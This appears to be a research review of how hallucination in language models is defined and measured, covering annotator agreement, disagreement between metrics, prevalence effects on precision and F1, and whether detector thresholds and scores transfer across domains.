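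The choice of definition greatly affects the numbers. Kim and colleagues asked two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, trivia and general-knowledge questions without giving them any documents. When a model got a question wrong, they tried paraphrases of it, several instructions and five settings for how randomly the model picks its words. If any variation produced the right answer, they labelled the error a semantic illusion, since the model evidently had the knowledge. If none did, they labelled the error a confabulation if the model never expressed doubt, and expressed uncertainty if it did so at least once. They don't count expressed uncertainty as hallucination.

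They did this twice. The second time, they added one instruction telling the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain.

| Label | Answer-only instructions | With "I don't know" allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic illusion | 62% | 64% |
| Confabulation | 36% | 4% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 2% | 32% |

Under their definition, hallucinations make up 98% of the wrong cases in one column and 68% in the other. Under the most common definition in the audit, any factual error, it's less clear how to count "I don't know", because it is neither correct nor false. Two teams with the same model could therefore report quite different hallucination rates just because one invites the model to admit ignorance and leaves those replies out of the count.

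Kim and colleagues also tested 14 published methods for detecting or fixing hallucinations. Seven of them use signs of uncertainty to give each answer a hallucination score. With answer-only instructions, their average score was 0.61 for expressed uncertainty, 0.54 for confabulations and 0.43 for semantic illusions. When the instructions allowed "I don't know", they missed half of the remaining confabulations. Kim and colleagues conclude that such detectors mostly pick up expressed uncertainty, and that a detector can look good in a test just by flagging it.

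That conclusion calls for caution for two reasons. Scores varied widely between methods, with standard deviations of 0.20 to 0.25, so the order of the averages may not hold for a particular detector. More importantly, the labels apply to whole questions, but the detectors scored only the answer to the original prompt. A question is labeled as expressed uncertainty if the model voiced doubt in any variation, even if its original answer was confident and wrong, so some of the high scores may be correct detections. The experiment also tested factuality rather than grounding, because the model had no context to ground its answers in.

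Kulkarni and colleagues provide better evidence that metrics treat refusals differently. They noticed that Gemma models often declined to answer. K-BERTScore, which measures how close an answer is in meaning to the source text, gave these models low scores because a refusal has little in common with any source. A trained classifier and a GPT-4 judge gave them higher scores because a refusal contains nothing false. The metrics often pointed to opposite conclusions about how much the models hallucinated, even though each worked as designed.

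### A single definition with explicit settings

Liu and colleagues propose a way out, which is to use one definition but make every evaluator state the settings. There are three of these:

- the reference world W, which fixes what is true for the task
- the view V, which is the part of that world the model can see
- the conflict policy P, which says which source wins when two disagree.

Together these give a truth function T, which marks each claim as true, false or unknown. If x is the input, y the answer and C(y) the set of claims in the answer, then y contains a hallucination when

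T(x, c) = false for at least one claim c in C(y)

One of their examples involves Freedonia, a country invented for a 1933 Marx Brothers film. A user asks for its capital, and the system retrieves a page saying Freedonia is fictional and has no real capital. The model answers that the capital is Freedstadt and the population is two million. The policy gives the retrieved page priority over the model's memory, so the claim about the capital is false and the answer contains a hallucination. The population figure is unknown rather than false, because the page doesn't address it.

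If the model had given only the population, the answer would have counted as clean, although a user would surely regard it as made up. Many grounding metrics are designed to catch that kind of claim. An evaluator could get closer to those metrics by treating the documents as complete, so that anything they leave out counts as false. But then it would be "false" that a British gas engineer has to be on the Gas Safe Register if a housing association's page didn't say so. It would be simpler to let evaluators decide whether unknown claims count as hallucinations, and to report that decision with the other settings.

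Some researchers think hallucination is really a calibration problem, in which models guess because their training rewards a guess over an admission of ignorance. Liu and colleagues agree that better calibration would help, but point out that it can hide a gap in knowledge without filling it. A web-browsing agent that doesn't know a page has a "Submit" button can avoid a false statement by admitting it is unsure, but it still fails to submit the form. Others doubt that summarisation, question answering and web browsing need a common definition, since each field has its own working remedies. Liu and colleagues reply that a model can improve on summary faithfulness while getting worse on factual accuracy, and that stating the reference used for each measurement shows why the two results don't conflict.

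The proposal leaves some of the hardest choices to whoever designs the evaluation, including how to split an answer into claims. Its definition excludes vague hedges such as "X is likely true" unless the model attaches a figure that someone could test. Liu and colleagues also concede that conflict policies can be subjective. Still, written settings would prevent a company from accidentally comparing a contradiction-only score with a strict one. Even with the same settings, two people might label the same answer differently.

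### How far human labellers agree

Developers usually check a metric against human labels, so those labels need to be stable. FaithBench is a demanding test of this. Bao and colleagues, most of them from Vectara, collected summaries of 66 short passages by ten language models. They kept passages where popular detectors disagreed about most of the summaries, reasoning that people needn't spend time on obvious cases. Eleven annotators, mostly specialists in hallucination detection, marked every suspicious stretch of text and gave it one of three labels:

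- "unwanted" for a clear hallucination that isn't benign
- "benign" for a clear hallucination that a reader would accept
- "questionable" for text that reasonable people might classify differently.

The annotators first worked alone and then discussed their disagreements. Bao and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. For the clear-cut labels, "unwanted" and "consistent" (no hallucination), alpha was 0.748. It fell to 0.679 when they grouped benign cases with consistent ones, and to 0.58 when they also kept questionable cases as a separate category. Before any discussion, alpha was sometimes as low as 0.

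These are hard cases, so agreement on ordinary answers should be higher. But the published figures measure agreement after the labelers had discussed the cases, a step most companies skip when they pay for labels. Agreement between two people labeling difficult answers independently may be much lower than 0.68.

The annotators' doubts also affect how the models compare. The table shows the share of summaries that count as hallucinated for four of the ten models, and each model's rank, where 1st is the lowest rate.

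| Model | Unwanted only | Also questionable | Also benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39% (1st) | 52% (1st) | 66% (2nd) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44% (2nd) | 54% (2nd) | 62% (1st) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49% (4th) | 62% (5th) | 84% (7th) |
| Phi-3 Mini | 64% (7th) | 74% (7th) | 79% (5th) |

If only unwanted hallucinations count, Claude 3.5 Sonnet beats Phi-3 Mini by 15 percentage points. If benign ones also count, it loses by 5, because the only hallucinations in 21% of its summaries were benign. The swap between the two GPT models means less, since a three-point gap is only about two summaries. All four models are old, and the rates apply only to summaries of passages that detectors found difficult. But the reversal doesn't depend on errors by the annotators or a metric, so buyers who welcome useful additions should choose differently from buyers who dislike all additions.

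Newer work suggests that people can agree fairly well, at least on a graded scale. In Tang and colleagues' study, two annotators separately rated 6,640 outputs for hallucination. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.759 and were within one point of each other 91% of the time. But rank correlation doesn't show whether one annotator is consistently harsher than the other, which would change a hallucination rate.

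Labelling errors also make a metric look better or worse than it is, by an amount that depends on the deployment. Suppose a metric never makes a mistake, but the labellers catch only 90% of hallucinated answers and wrongly mark 5% of grounded ones as hallucinated. Suppose also that two deployments each produce 1,000 answers.

| | Deployment A | Deployment B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly hallucinated answers | 100 | 400 |
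| Hallucinations the labellers mark | 90 | 360 |
| Grounded answers they wrongly mark | 45 | 30 |
| Apparent sensitivity of the metric | 90 of 135 = 67% | 360 of 390 = 92% |

A team in A would conclude that the metric misses a third of all hallucinations, even though every apparent miss is a labelling error. Comparing the two sensitivities would also lead the company to conclude wrongly that the metric behaves differently in A and B. The gap comes entirely from prevalence, because when real hallucinations are rare, wrongly marked answers make up a larger share of those that people label as hallucinations. Before blaming a metric for poor agreement with people, a team should therefore have several people label a sample and check how well they agree with each other.

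### Several metrics on the same answers

Kulkarni and colleagues ran the broadest of these comparisons. They tested 37 language models from five families, ranging from 125 million to 70 billion parameters, on four dialogue and question-answering datasets. The models generated text with five decoding methods, which are rules for choosing the next word. Two of the datasets, Begin and HaluEval, already contained answers labeled for hallucination, so the team could check each metric against those labels.

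The table shows four of the metrics. Critic is an entailment classifier trained on dialogue data, Q² is a question-answering check, and K-BERTScore is the similarity measure that penalized Gemma's refusals. Critic and GPT-4 give yes/no labels, which Kulkarni and colleagues scored with weighted F1, a measure that reflects both missed cases and false alarms. They scored Q² and K-BERTScore by the area under the precision-recall curve. Guessing gives about 0.50 to 0.56 on F1 and 0.50 on the area measure, so it's safer to compare figures within a column than across columns.

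| Test set | Critic | GPT-4 | Q² | K-BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begin, CMU dialogues | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Begin, TC dialogues | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Begin, WoW dialogues | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| HaluEval, dialogues | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| HaluEval, question answering | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

Critic does best on Begin's WoW dialogues, at 0.83, and falls to 0.49 on HaluEval's dialogues, which is no better than guessing. Both sets are dialogue, so having learned only from dialogue wouldn't explain the drop. But ordinary pretrained models wrote the answers in Begin, while ChatGPT wrote those in HaluEval, and Critic may have learned what mistakes look like in one kind of model's writing. K-BERTScore does worst on the WoW dialogues and best on HaluEval's questions, so a team would pick a different metric depending on which dataset it tested.

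The metrics also correlated weakly with one another. The consistency score from UniEval, another trained evaluator, had a moderate negative correlation with GPT-4's verdicts on Begin. K-BERTScore and Q² had a mild positive correlation on every dataset, but the metrics agreed substantially only on the WoW dialogues. Combining five metrics into one didn't solve the problem either, as the combination scored 0.96 on WoW and 0.42 on HaluEval's dialogues.

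Some of the agreement that did appear was misleading. On the CMU and TC parts of Begin, K-BERTScore and the consistency score agreed on the correct label for over 80% of answers. But Kulkarni and colleagues found that both metrics, at their best thresholds, labelled every answer a hallucination. Most answers in those sets were hallucinated, so both metrics were usually right without distinguishing hallucinated answers from grounded ones. A company that compares two of its own metrics by percentage agreement could be misled in the same way when most answers are grounded. If 95% of answers are grounded, two metrics that never flag anything will agree on every answer and be right 95% of the time.

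GPT-4 was the steadiest metric, staying between 0.66 and 0.84 on all five sets. It is several generations old, so a current judge would probably do better. The comparison doesn't include Ragas or HHEM, so it provides little evidence of how closely today's most popular grounding tools agree. The weak correlations are good evidence that older classifiers and similarity scores aren't interchangeable, which matters to anyone comparing current figures with those from a few years ago.

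Bao and colleagues did test HHEM. On FaithBench, with questionable cases counted as hallucinations, the paid HHEM-2.1 had a balanced accuracy of 55.7%, where guessing would give 50%. The best of the twelve detectors they tried, a GPT-4 Turbo judge, reached 57.7%. Most detectors were bound to do badly because Bao and colleagues chose passages that detectors disagreed about, and accuracy on typical answers is certainly higher. But the results do show that when popular detectors conflict, even the best of them is too inaccurate to decide which is right.

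### What the detectors respond to

Correlations can show that two metrics disagree, but not what affects each one. Researchers can find that out by changing one feature of an answer at a time. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues, 2025) does this for three statistics computed from a model's internal activity. Two of them, the hidden score and matrix entropy, are different measures of how spread out the model's activations are over the words of an answer. The third, the attention score, measures how much each word attends to itself.

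The test answers came from a template. A correct one might state that the answer to "What is 46 × 53?" is 2438. Yeats and colleagues made faulty versions by changing the number, inserting a word such as "probably", pairing the answer with an unrelated question, repeating the sentence with conflicting numbers, or cutting it short. They fed the finished text to Llama 3.1 8B and recorded its activity. The table gives the AUROC for each fault at its most severe, with arithmetic, history and word-counting questions pooled.

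| Change to the answer | Hidden score | Matrix entropy | Attention score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Hedged with "probably" or similar | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Answers a different question | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Repeats itself with conflicting numbers | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Cut off early | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

All three detectors performed close to chance on plain wrong answers, which most people would consider the central case of hallucination, but much better on irrelevant ones. Matrix entropy separated self-contradictory answers from correct ones perfectly, while the hidden score rated nearly all of them as less hallucinated than the correct ones. For every detector, a hedged but correct answer also stood out slightly more than a confident wrong one, which fits Kim and colleagues' suspicion that detectors respond to expressed doubt.

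The contradictory answers were also repetitive, so matrix entropy may be reacting to repetition rather than contradiction. Each figure is the best result from any of the model's 32 layers, which makes the detectors look better than they are, and numerical templates are much simpler than real answers. The weak result for wrong numbers is partly due to pooling, since the hidden score reached 0.92 on arithmetic alone. Yeats and colleagues addressed this by comparing each answer's score with the scores of near copies, made by adding or subtracting 1, 2 or 5. On the pooled questions, this raised the hidden score's AUROC to 0.96 even for the mildest errors. It's much less clear how to make near copies of a sentence about refund terms than of a number.

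Kim and colleagues also found that different detectors did best on different kinds of error. Detectors based on verbal signs of doubt did best on expressed uncertainty, and those based on the model's internal activity were the best of the uncertainty-based methods at detecting confabulations. Methods that compare several sampled answers corrected the most semantic illusions, as one would expect, because those are the errors where the model's answers vary. So the ranking of two detectors could easily reverse between deployments with different mixes of error.

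### Distinct constructs with the same name

The metrics may disagree because each is a good measure of something different, in which case the only mistake is to call them all hallucination scores. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, raise this possibility about benchmarks in general. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, dropped eight benchmarks with unreliable rankings, and asked whether benchmarks that claim to measure the same concept rank the models in the same order. Benchmarks of abilities such as reasoning mostly did, but safety benchmarks often didn't, even when they shared a label such as "bias" or "refusal".

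None of the 56 benchmarks is a dedicated test of hallucination or groundedness. The two summarisation benchmarks score word overlap with a reference summary, which is a poor measure of faithfulness. The closest is TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. Desai and colleagues classify it as a test of knowledge.

TruthfulQA does seem to fit in the knowledge group. Desai and colleagues predicted whether a model would get an item right, using either one ability score for a pair of benchmarks or a separate score for each. Within the knowledge group, separate scores improved the AUROC of the predictions by an average of only 0.002. The group had four benchmarks in this analysis (TruthfulQA, a general exam, a medical exam and a science quiz), so three of the six pairs include TruthfulQA. The average could hide an exception, but it suggests that models score well on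 TruthfulQA largely because they know more. Knowledge is reasonable to measure, but a retrieval team needs to know whether its assistant sticks to its documents.

Shared methods can also create agreement. Using benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, Desai and colleagues tested whether a shared concept or a shared format better predicts how strongly two benchmarks correlate. Shared format was the better predictor, particularly when they compared benchmarks scored by a language-model judge with all the others. In that comparison, the shared concept had no positive effect. Campbell and Fiske found the same problem in the schoolchildren's ratings of one another. The evidence here is less clear, because nearly all the benchmarks with a language-model judge were tests of refusal, which makes it difficult to separate the effect of the judge from the effect of the topic. Still, the result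 is another reason to give little weight to agreement between judges with similar prompts.

Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026), in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, use a familiar name for a distinct construct. Their scale is a ten-item questionnaire that people fill in after using a chatbot, covering accuracy, sources, coherence, deceptive presentation and response to correction. In a study with 193 participants, the items showed good internal consistency, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.87 (the maximum is normally 1). Müller and colleagues state that the scale measures perceived reliability and that nobody has yet compared it with an objective measure of hallucination. The scale could measure users' trust in a system very well and still correlate weakly with groundedness, since users may rate a fluent invention highly.

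The charitable reading explains some of the evidence well. The metrics that disagreed about Gemma's refusals were measuring different things, and two buyers may rank Claude 3.5 Sonnet differently because only one of them minds benign additions. But it doesn't explain why Critic, which is meant to identify unfaithful replies in dialogue, did no better than guessing on HaluEval's labelled dialogues, or why two metrics flag every answer. To tell whether a metric uses a different definition or simply fails, a team needs labels that follow the metric's own definition. If a contradiction-only metric matches the labels of people who were asked only about contradictions, its low correlation with a strict groundedness score is no cause for concern.

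A composite score can also be valid when its parts barely correlate. Desai and colleagues mention the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns by adding up marks for five signs, including pulse and breathing. The total is useful even if the signs don't rise and fall together, but every hospital uses the same five signs and weights them equally. A hallucination rate that combines contradictions, additions, doubtful inferences and refusals has no fixed weights, because the weight of each part depends on how often the deployment produces it.

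## Do scores carry over from one subject domain to another?

Suppose a company uses the same metric for a legal search tool and an assistant that summarises medical notes, and the metric flags 12% of the legal answers and 4% of the medical ones. Hallucinations may be more prevalent in the legal answers, which is the difference a hallucination rate should measure. The metric's error rates may also differ, if it misses more medical errors or raises more false alarms about legal text, or the two teams may define "hallucination" differently. Either of these would make the comparison misleading. Many published tests of whether metrics "transfer" between domains change prevalence, error rates and definitions all at once.

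### Prevalence and the value of a flag

Hallucination rates can vary a lot even within one profession. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), an annotator checked every law and precedent that language models mentioned in their exam answers. The models got 66.9% of the precedents wrong but only 14.8% of the laws. Those figures measure factuality, but a legal assistant that mostly discusses case law could easily hallucinate more than one that mostly discusses statutes.

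*Robust Summarization of Doctor-Patient Conversations* (2026) describes a competition in which a judge model, Gemma 4 31B, split each medical note into claims and checked them against the transcript. The judge flagged only 0.08% of the best system's claims.

Low prevalence makes each flag less trustworthy. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is the number of hallucinations caught divided by all flags:

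Precision = Se·π / (Se·π + (1 − Sp)(1 − π))

The denominator of the fraction is the flagged rate from the earlier discussion of yes/no metrics. In the table, which is for 10,000 answers, sensitivity stays at 0.80 and specificity at 0.98, and only prevalence changes.

| Prevalence | Hallucinations caught | False alarms | Precision | Flagged rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,600 | 160 | 91% | 17.6% |
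| 5% | 400 | 190 | 68% | 5.9% |
| 1% | 80 | 198 | 29% | 2.8% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 200 | 4% | 2.1% |

The metric is invariant here, since it treats equally grounded answers alike in every row. But where 1% of answers contain hallucinations, a reviewer would find that seven in ten flags are false alarms, and might reasonably conclude that the metric doesn't work in that domain. The dashboard also becomes less informative. Cutting hallucinations from 1% to 0.1% lowers the flagged rate by only 0.7 percentage points, because nearly all the remaining flags are false.

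At low prevalence, precision depends much more on specificity than on sensitivity. If 1% of answers are hallucinated, catching every hallucination would raise precision from 29% to only 34%, while raising specificity to 0.998 would bring it to 80%. The Gemma judge must have had very high specificity on the best system's notes, because wrongly flagging even 2% of sound claims would have produced a rate well above 0.08%. We can't tell from that rate how many real errors the judge missed.

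In *CARE* (2026), a paper on medical summaries, an automated labeller and two clinicians marked hallucinated sentences in three datasets. The clinicians marked about 2.5% to 7% of sentences. By the published counts, the labeller's specificity was 96% to 98%, but its precision, averaged over the two clinicians, was only 0.66, 0.39 and 0.25. Its sensitivity ranged from 0.42 to 0.67, but that variation may be chance, because the clinicians marked only two or three sentences each in the smallest dataset.

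### What the label means in each field

Sensitivity and specificity depend on what people label as a hallucination. Suppose a doctor's note records that a patient takes metformin, and the summary adds that the patient has type 2 diabetes. That is a reasonable guess, although doctors also prescribe metformin for polycystic ovary syndrome. The annotation prompt in *AgenticSum* (2026), a system for summarising clinical notes, forbids using clinical knowledge or plausible inference, so the diagnosis would count as a hallucination.

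*ReLay* (2026), another medical project, treats added knowledge differently. It evaluates plain-language summaries of medical research, checking claims that restate the source against the source abstract and claims that explain it against other medical literature. A sentence explaining that metformin lowers blood sugar could therefore get full marks in *ReLay* and fail under *AgenticSum*'s rule. Both approaches suit their purpose, since patients need explanations and a clinical record shouldn't contain guesses.

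Legal evaluations also differ in whether they check answers against the supplied documents or against the law itself. *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026), which covers Canadian case law, scores the share of claims that the supplied documents support, but not whether the answer is legally correct. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Framework for the Nepali Legal Domain Question Answering* (2026), the groundedness prompt also tells the judge not to make inferences. The Japanese bar exam study instead compared each citation with the actual law. A tool that repeats a repealed statute from its documents would pass the first two checks and could fail the third.

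A mismatch between the grading instructions and the task can also look like a weakness in the metric. Jing, Billa and Godbout (2024), in *On A Scale From 1 to 5*, tested judges on four datasets from the travel company Expedia. One task was to write property descriptions from a list of facts. The writing model was free to choose expressive adjectives, but the grading instructions penalised adjectives with no basis in the source. Every judge performed poorly on this dataset, and Jing and colleagues traced the problem to that contradiction. They recommend adapting the instructions to each use. That would make the scores more useful to the team writing property descriptions but harder to compare with scores for customer-service summaries.

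### Error rates on fourteen datasets

In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) report the most thorough test of whether error rates stay the same. They ran five evaluators on 11 human-labelled collections of summaries, retrieval-based answers and other text. They split one collection, RAGTruth, into four because it covers several tasks, which made 14 datasets in all. The evaluators were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and three versions of MiniCheck, the largest being Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B. Each one labelled claims, usually single sentences, as fully supported by a document or not.

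GPT-4 Turbo and Bespoke-7B each averaged about 77% balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity), but they often flagged different claims. Godbole and Jia divided the number of claims that both evaluators flagged by the number that at least one flagged. The result was below 50% on five datasets and below 65% on nine. A developer who reads flagged claims to find out what is going wrong could therefore reach different conclusions depending on the evaluator.

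Their error rates also varied across datasets. Godbole and Jia treat a supported claim as the positive case, so the table shows their figures converted to this report's definitions, in which sensitivity refers to unsupported claims.

| Dataset | GPT-4 Turbo: Se | GPT-4 Turbo: Sp | Bespoke-7B: Se | Bespoke-7B: Sp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TofuEval, media interviews | 40.7% | 96.3% | 52.5% | 91.6% |
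| TofuEval, council meetings | 70.2% | 92.2% | 63.7% | 90.6% |
| RAGTruth, recent news | 66.3% | 94.9% | 57.8% | 94.5% |
| RAGTruth, web questions | 73.0% | 83.1% | 74.8% | 81.2% |
| RAGTruth, business data | 76.9% | 92.6% | 82.4% | 80.8% |
| ExpertQA, specialist questions | 53.1% | 68.5% | 66.8% | 53.2% |

On ExpertQA, the evaluators GPT-4 Turbo and Bespoke-7B have nearly the same balanced accuracy, but GPT-4 Turbo misses almost half of the unsupported claims, while Bespoke-7B wrongly flags almost half of the supported ones. A hospital that wants to catch as many errors as possible would prefer Bespoke-7B, and a shop that wants few interruptions would prefer GPT-4 Turbo, but neither could tell this from balanced accuracy alone.

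The rows from RAGTruth are the best evidence against invariance. Different teams built the 11 collections, so a difference between, say, TofuEval and ExpertQA could reflect different labelling habits. But the RAGTruth rows come from one labelling project and the same six language models, and Bespoke-7B still wrongly flags 5.5% of supported claims about recent news and 18.8% of those answering web questions. If two products, one covering recent news and the other answering web questions, each had 5% unsupported claims, Bespoke-7B would flag about 8% of claims in the first and 22% in the second.

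The evaluators also misestimated systems' overall hallucination rates, sometimes too low and sometimes too high. GPT-3.5 Turbo underestimated the share of unsupported claims by 1 to 6 percentage points for all six models that summarised interviews, and overestimated it by 10 to 21 points for all six that summarised council meetings. The errors grew when Godbole and Jia counted a summary as hallucinated if any sentence in it was unsupported. For one model, people found unsupported sentences in 49% of the interview summaries, while GPT-4 Turbo flagged 19% and MiniCheck-RoBERTa flagged 79%, although the two evaluators' balanced accuracies on that dataset were within half a point of each other.

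Godbole and Jia found that all five evaluators relied heavily on shared wording, which helps explain these shifts. The evaluators tended to reject supported claims that paraphrased the source and accept unsupported claims that copied most of their words from it. In summaries and long answers, they caught only about half of these copied, unsupported claims. The effect could easily vary by subject. Evaluators would miss errors in a legal tool that quotes statutes at length and raise false alarms about a patient leaflet that puts everything in simpler words. Finance has a related problem, since a sentence can look right except for one wrong figure. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) concludes that common strict metrics substantially underestimate hallucination in models adapted to finance.

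The other bias affected claims that combine distant parts of a document, because some evaluators check each claim against one chunk at a time. To isolate the effect, Godbole and Jia made Bespoke-7B process documents in chunks of about 500 tokens. The model's false-alarm rate on Wice, a dataset of claims from Wikipedia, rose from 15.7% to 35.7%.

They also tried moving the evaluator's threshold, normally 0.5. They chose a threshold for Bespoke-7B using labelled RAGTruth answers from one language model, then tested it on answers from the other five. The table shows the average error in the estimated hallucination rate, in percentage points.

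| RAGTruth subset | Threshold of 0.5 | Tuned to match the human rate | Tuned for balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail news | 3.9 | 1.9 | 14.8 |
| Recent news | 3.0 | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| Web questions | 14.4 | 3.4 | 20.2 |
| Business data | 15.4 | 6.0 | 19.3 |

Tuning the threshold to match the human rate improved the estimated rate in every subset, because it makes misses and false alarms cancel out. An evaluator that misses 50 hallucinations and wrongly flags 50 sound claims still reports the right total. The cancellation depends on how common hallucinations are, so a threshold that works today can become less accurate if they become rarer. Godbole and Jia tuned and tested within the same subset, so the result doesn't show that a tuned threshold would work in a new subject. Tuning for balanced accuracy made the estimated rates worse, so a team has to choose between an accurate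 total and a better trade-off on individual claims.

### Tests of newer judges

All five evaluators are now out of date, and newer models have probably fixed some of these faults. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, gave seven language models the full text of recent decisions from New York's highest court and asked them to check short claims about each case. The claims imitate the notes lawyers put in brackets after a citation to say what a case decided. A language model wrote supported claims about 85 decisions and then faulty versions, for example by reversing the outcome or attributing the majority's view to a dissenting judge. The best models classified up to 97% of the 3,396 claims correctly.

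That is far better than GPT-4 Turbo's results on most of the older datasets, but the mix of errors probably inflates the models' scores. Half of the claims contradict the decision, and a quarter mention something that isn't in it. Demir and Canbaz found that missing support was harder to detect than contradiction and that invented but plausible citations reduced accuracy the most. The same judge would therefore be less accurate overall when checking a legal assistant that mostly invents citations, even if the judge's accuracy on each kind of error stayed the same.

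Deliberately created errors may also be easier to spot than natural ones. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) compared HaluEval, a dataset made by prompting a model to hallucinate, with datasets of errors that models made unprompted. A fine-tuned detector achieved an F1 score of 99.6% on HaluEval but only 66% to 69% on the natural errors. The natural errors must have been harder to detect, because differences in prevalence can't explain the drop. F1 depends on prevalence because it combines precision and sensitivity, and prevalence was 50% in HaluEval and between 29% and 45% in the other datasets. But a detector that separated the two classes as well as it did on HaluEval would still score about 99% at a prevalence of 29%.

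In medicine, *ReLay* tested GPT-5.2 as a judge on 77 claims that three medical annotators had also labelled. GPT-5.2 agreed with the majority label on 90.9% of the claims, and pairs of annotators agreed with each other on 86% to 90%. This is encouraging, but percentage agreement can look high when most claims are sound, and it doesn't separate misses from false alarms. The legal and medical tests also used different labels and kinds of claim, so their similar figures don't show that judges work equally well in both fields.

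### Thresholds moved between domains

*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) directly tested reusing a threshold across domains. Four small language models answered 50 questions in each of three domains, giving 200 answers per domain. Cherif scored the answers with six detection methods, chose the threshold that gave the best F1 in one domain, and applied it to the others. The table shows F1 averaged over the six methods.

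| Threshold chosen on | Tested on common sense | Tested on open questions | Tested on science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense (2.5% hallucinated) | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Open questions (74% hallucinated) | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Science (93% hallucinated) | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.85 |

A threshold from the science questions seems to transfer perfectly to open questions and fail completely on common sense. But class frequency accounts for much of this. If π is the prevalence, a detector that flags every answer has an F1 of

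F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

Flagging every answer as hallucinated gives an F1 of 0.96 for science, 0.85 for open questions and 0.05 for common sense. The transferred thresholds did no better than this on science or open questions, and barely better on common sense. When 93% of answers are hallucinated, as in science, the best threshold for F1 flags nearly everything. On common sense, where only five answers in 200 are wrong, almost all of those flags would be false.

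A detector with sensitivity and specificity fixed at 0.80 in every domain would show a similar drop in F1, scoring 0.88 on the science questions and 0.17 on common sense. Cherif sensibly concludes that each domain needs its own threshold, but the matrix doesn't show that the detectors respond differently to equally hallucinated answers in different domains.

AUROC is better for that purpose, because it compares hallucinated answers with clean ones and doesn't depend on how many there are of each. The entailment method had an AUROC of 0.62 on science and 0.41 on open questions, where 0.5 is chance. The gap may reflect a real change in the method's behaviour, but the science set contained only 14 clean answers. Cherif also labelled answers by matching them to a reference answer, so the study measures factuality more than groundedness.

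### Detectors that read a model's internal activity

AUROC can also mislead when researchers pool several domains. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines detectors such as ReDeEP, which uses a model's activations to estimate whether the model is drawing on the context or on its memory. On answers that Llama 2 7B wrote for RAGTruth, ReDeEP had an AUROC of 0.73 across all tasks, but only 0.64 within question answering, 0.58 within summarization and 0.40 within writing text from structured data.

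The overall figure is higher than all three because hallucinations are much more common in some tasks than in others. People found them in 86% of the texts written from structured data, 52% of the answers to questions and 46% of the summaries. A detector can therefore do well by recognising the task. Dubanowska and colleagues tested this with a rule that flags every text written from structured data and nothing else. Its AUROC was 0.71, almost as high as ReDeEP's, although the rule doesn't use the content of the answer. The prompts for that task contain data in a distinctive format, and a simple classifier could identify them from the activations every time. The same shortcut may explain some of the high scores of the observer probes that Rathmayr and colleagues tested on RAGTruth, so separate results for each task would be more informative.

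Dubanowska and colleagues then trained detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions. The score of a logistic regression on the model's activations fell from 0.80 to 0.51. This overstates the loss, because the 0.80 was pooled across tasks, and the same method had scored between 0.64 and 0.69 on the individual tasks. But 0.51 is still close to chance, and the mix of tasks can't explain a score that low. ReDeEP also scored only 0.50 on another dataset, Dolly, with settings chosen for RAGTruth, compared with 0.62 with settings chosen on Dolly itself.

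Earlier researchers had found that they could predict when a model would hallucinate from fewer than 0.1% of neurons of a certain type. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) trained classifiers to find such neurons in five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, using 1,000 questions from each of six domains, and tested every classifier on every domain. The average AUROC was 0.783 in a classifier's training domain and 0.563 in the other domains.

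The drop occurred in all five models, and prevalence can't explain it because AUROC doesn't depend on prevalence. Classifiers transferred better between some domains, such as law and science, where they scored about 0.70 to 0.72. Other pairs of domains scored worse than chance. In one model, a classifier trained on computer code scored 0.21 on moral questions, which means it usually gave right answers higher risk scores than wrong ones.

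Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that hallucination involves different neurons in different domains. Another possibility is that the label "hallucination" covered different kinds of error in each domain. They counted any wrong benchmark answer as a hallucination, and the benchmarks asked for trivia, the sentiment of financial news, moral judgements and security flaws in code. Misjudging whether a news item is positive is very different from inventing a fact. A classifier might also learn which answer option a model tends to get wrong in one benchmark, and that pattern could mislead the classifier in another. The experiment is strong evidence that these classifiers don't transfer, but weaker evidence that hallucination works differently in each subject. Some test sets were also very small, with as few as 26 answers.

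Some detectors' scores don't carry over even within medicine. In *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026), a detector for the medical model BioMistral-7B scored 0.954 on the artificially generated part of PubMedQA, a set of questions about research papers, after training on the same kind of question. It scored 0.737 on the expert-labelled part and 0.474 on questions from the United States medical licensing exam. If a vendor says a detector works "for healthcare", its scores could still vary as much between medical tasks as between separate professions.

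### Languages

There is little evidence on whether a bank that offers the same assistant in English and Nepali can compare its scores in the two languages. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) searched a large archive of language-technology papers and found 650 that mention language-model judges. Only 33 of them focused on multilingual settings or languages with little training data. The results in those 33 were inconsistent, and the researchers usually relied on one judge and tended to trust it too much.

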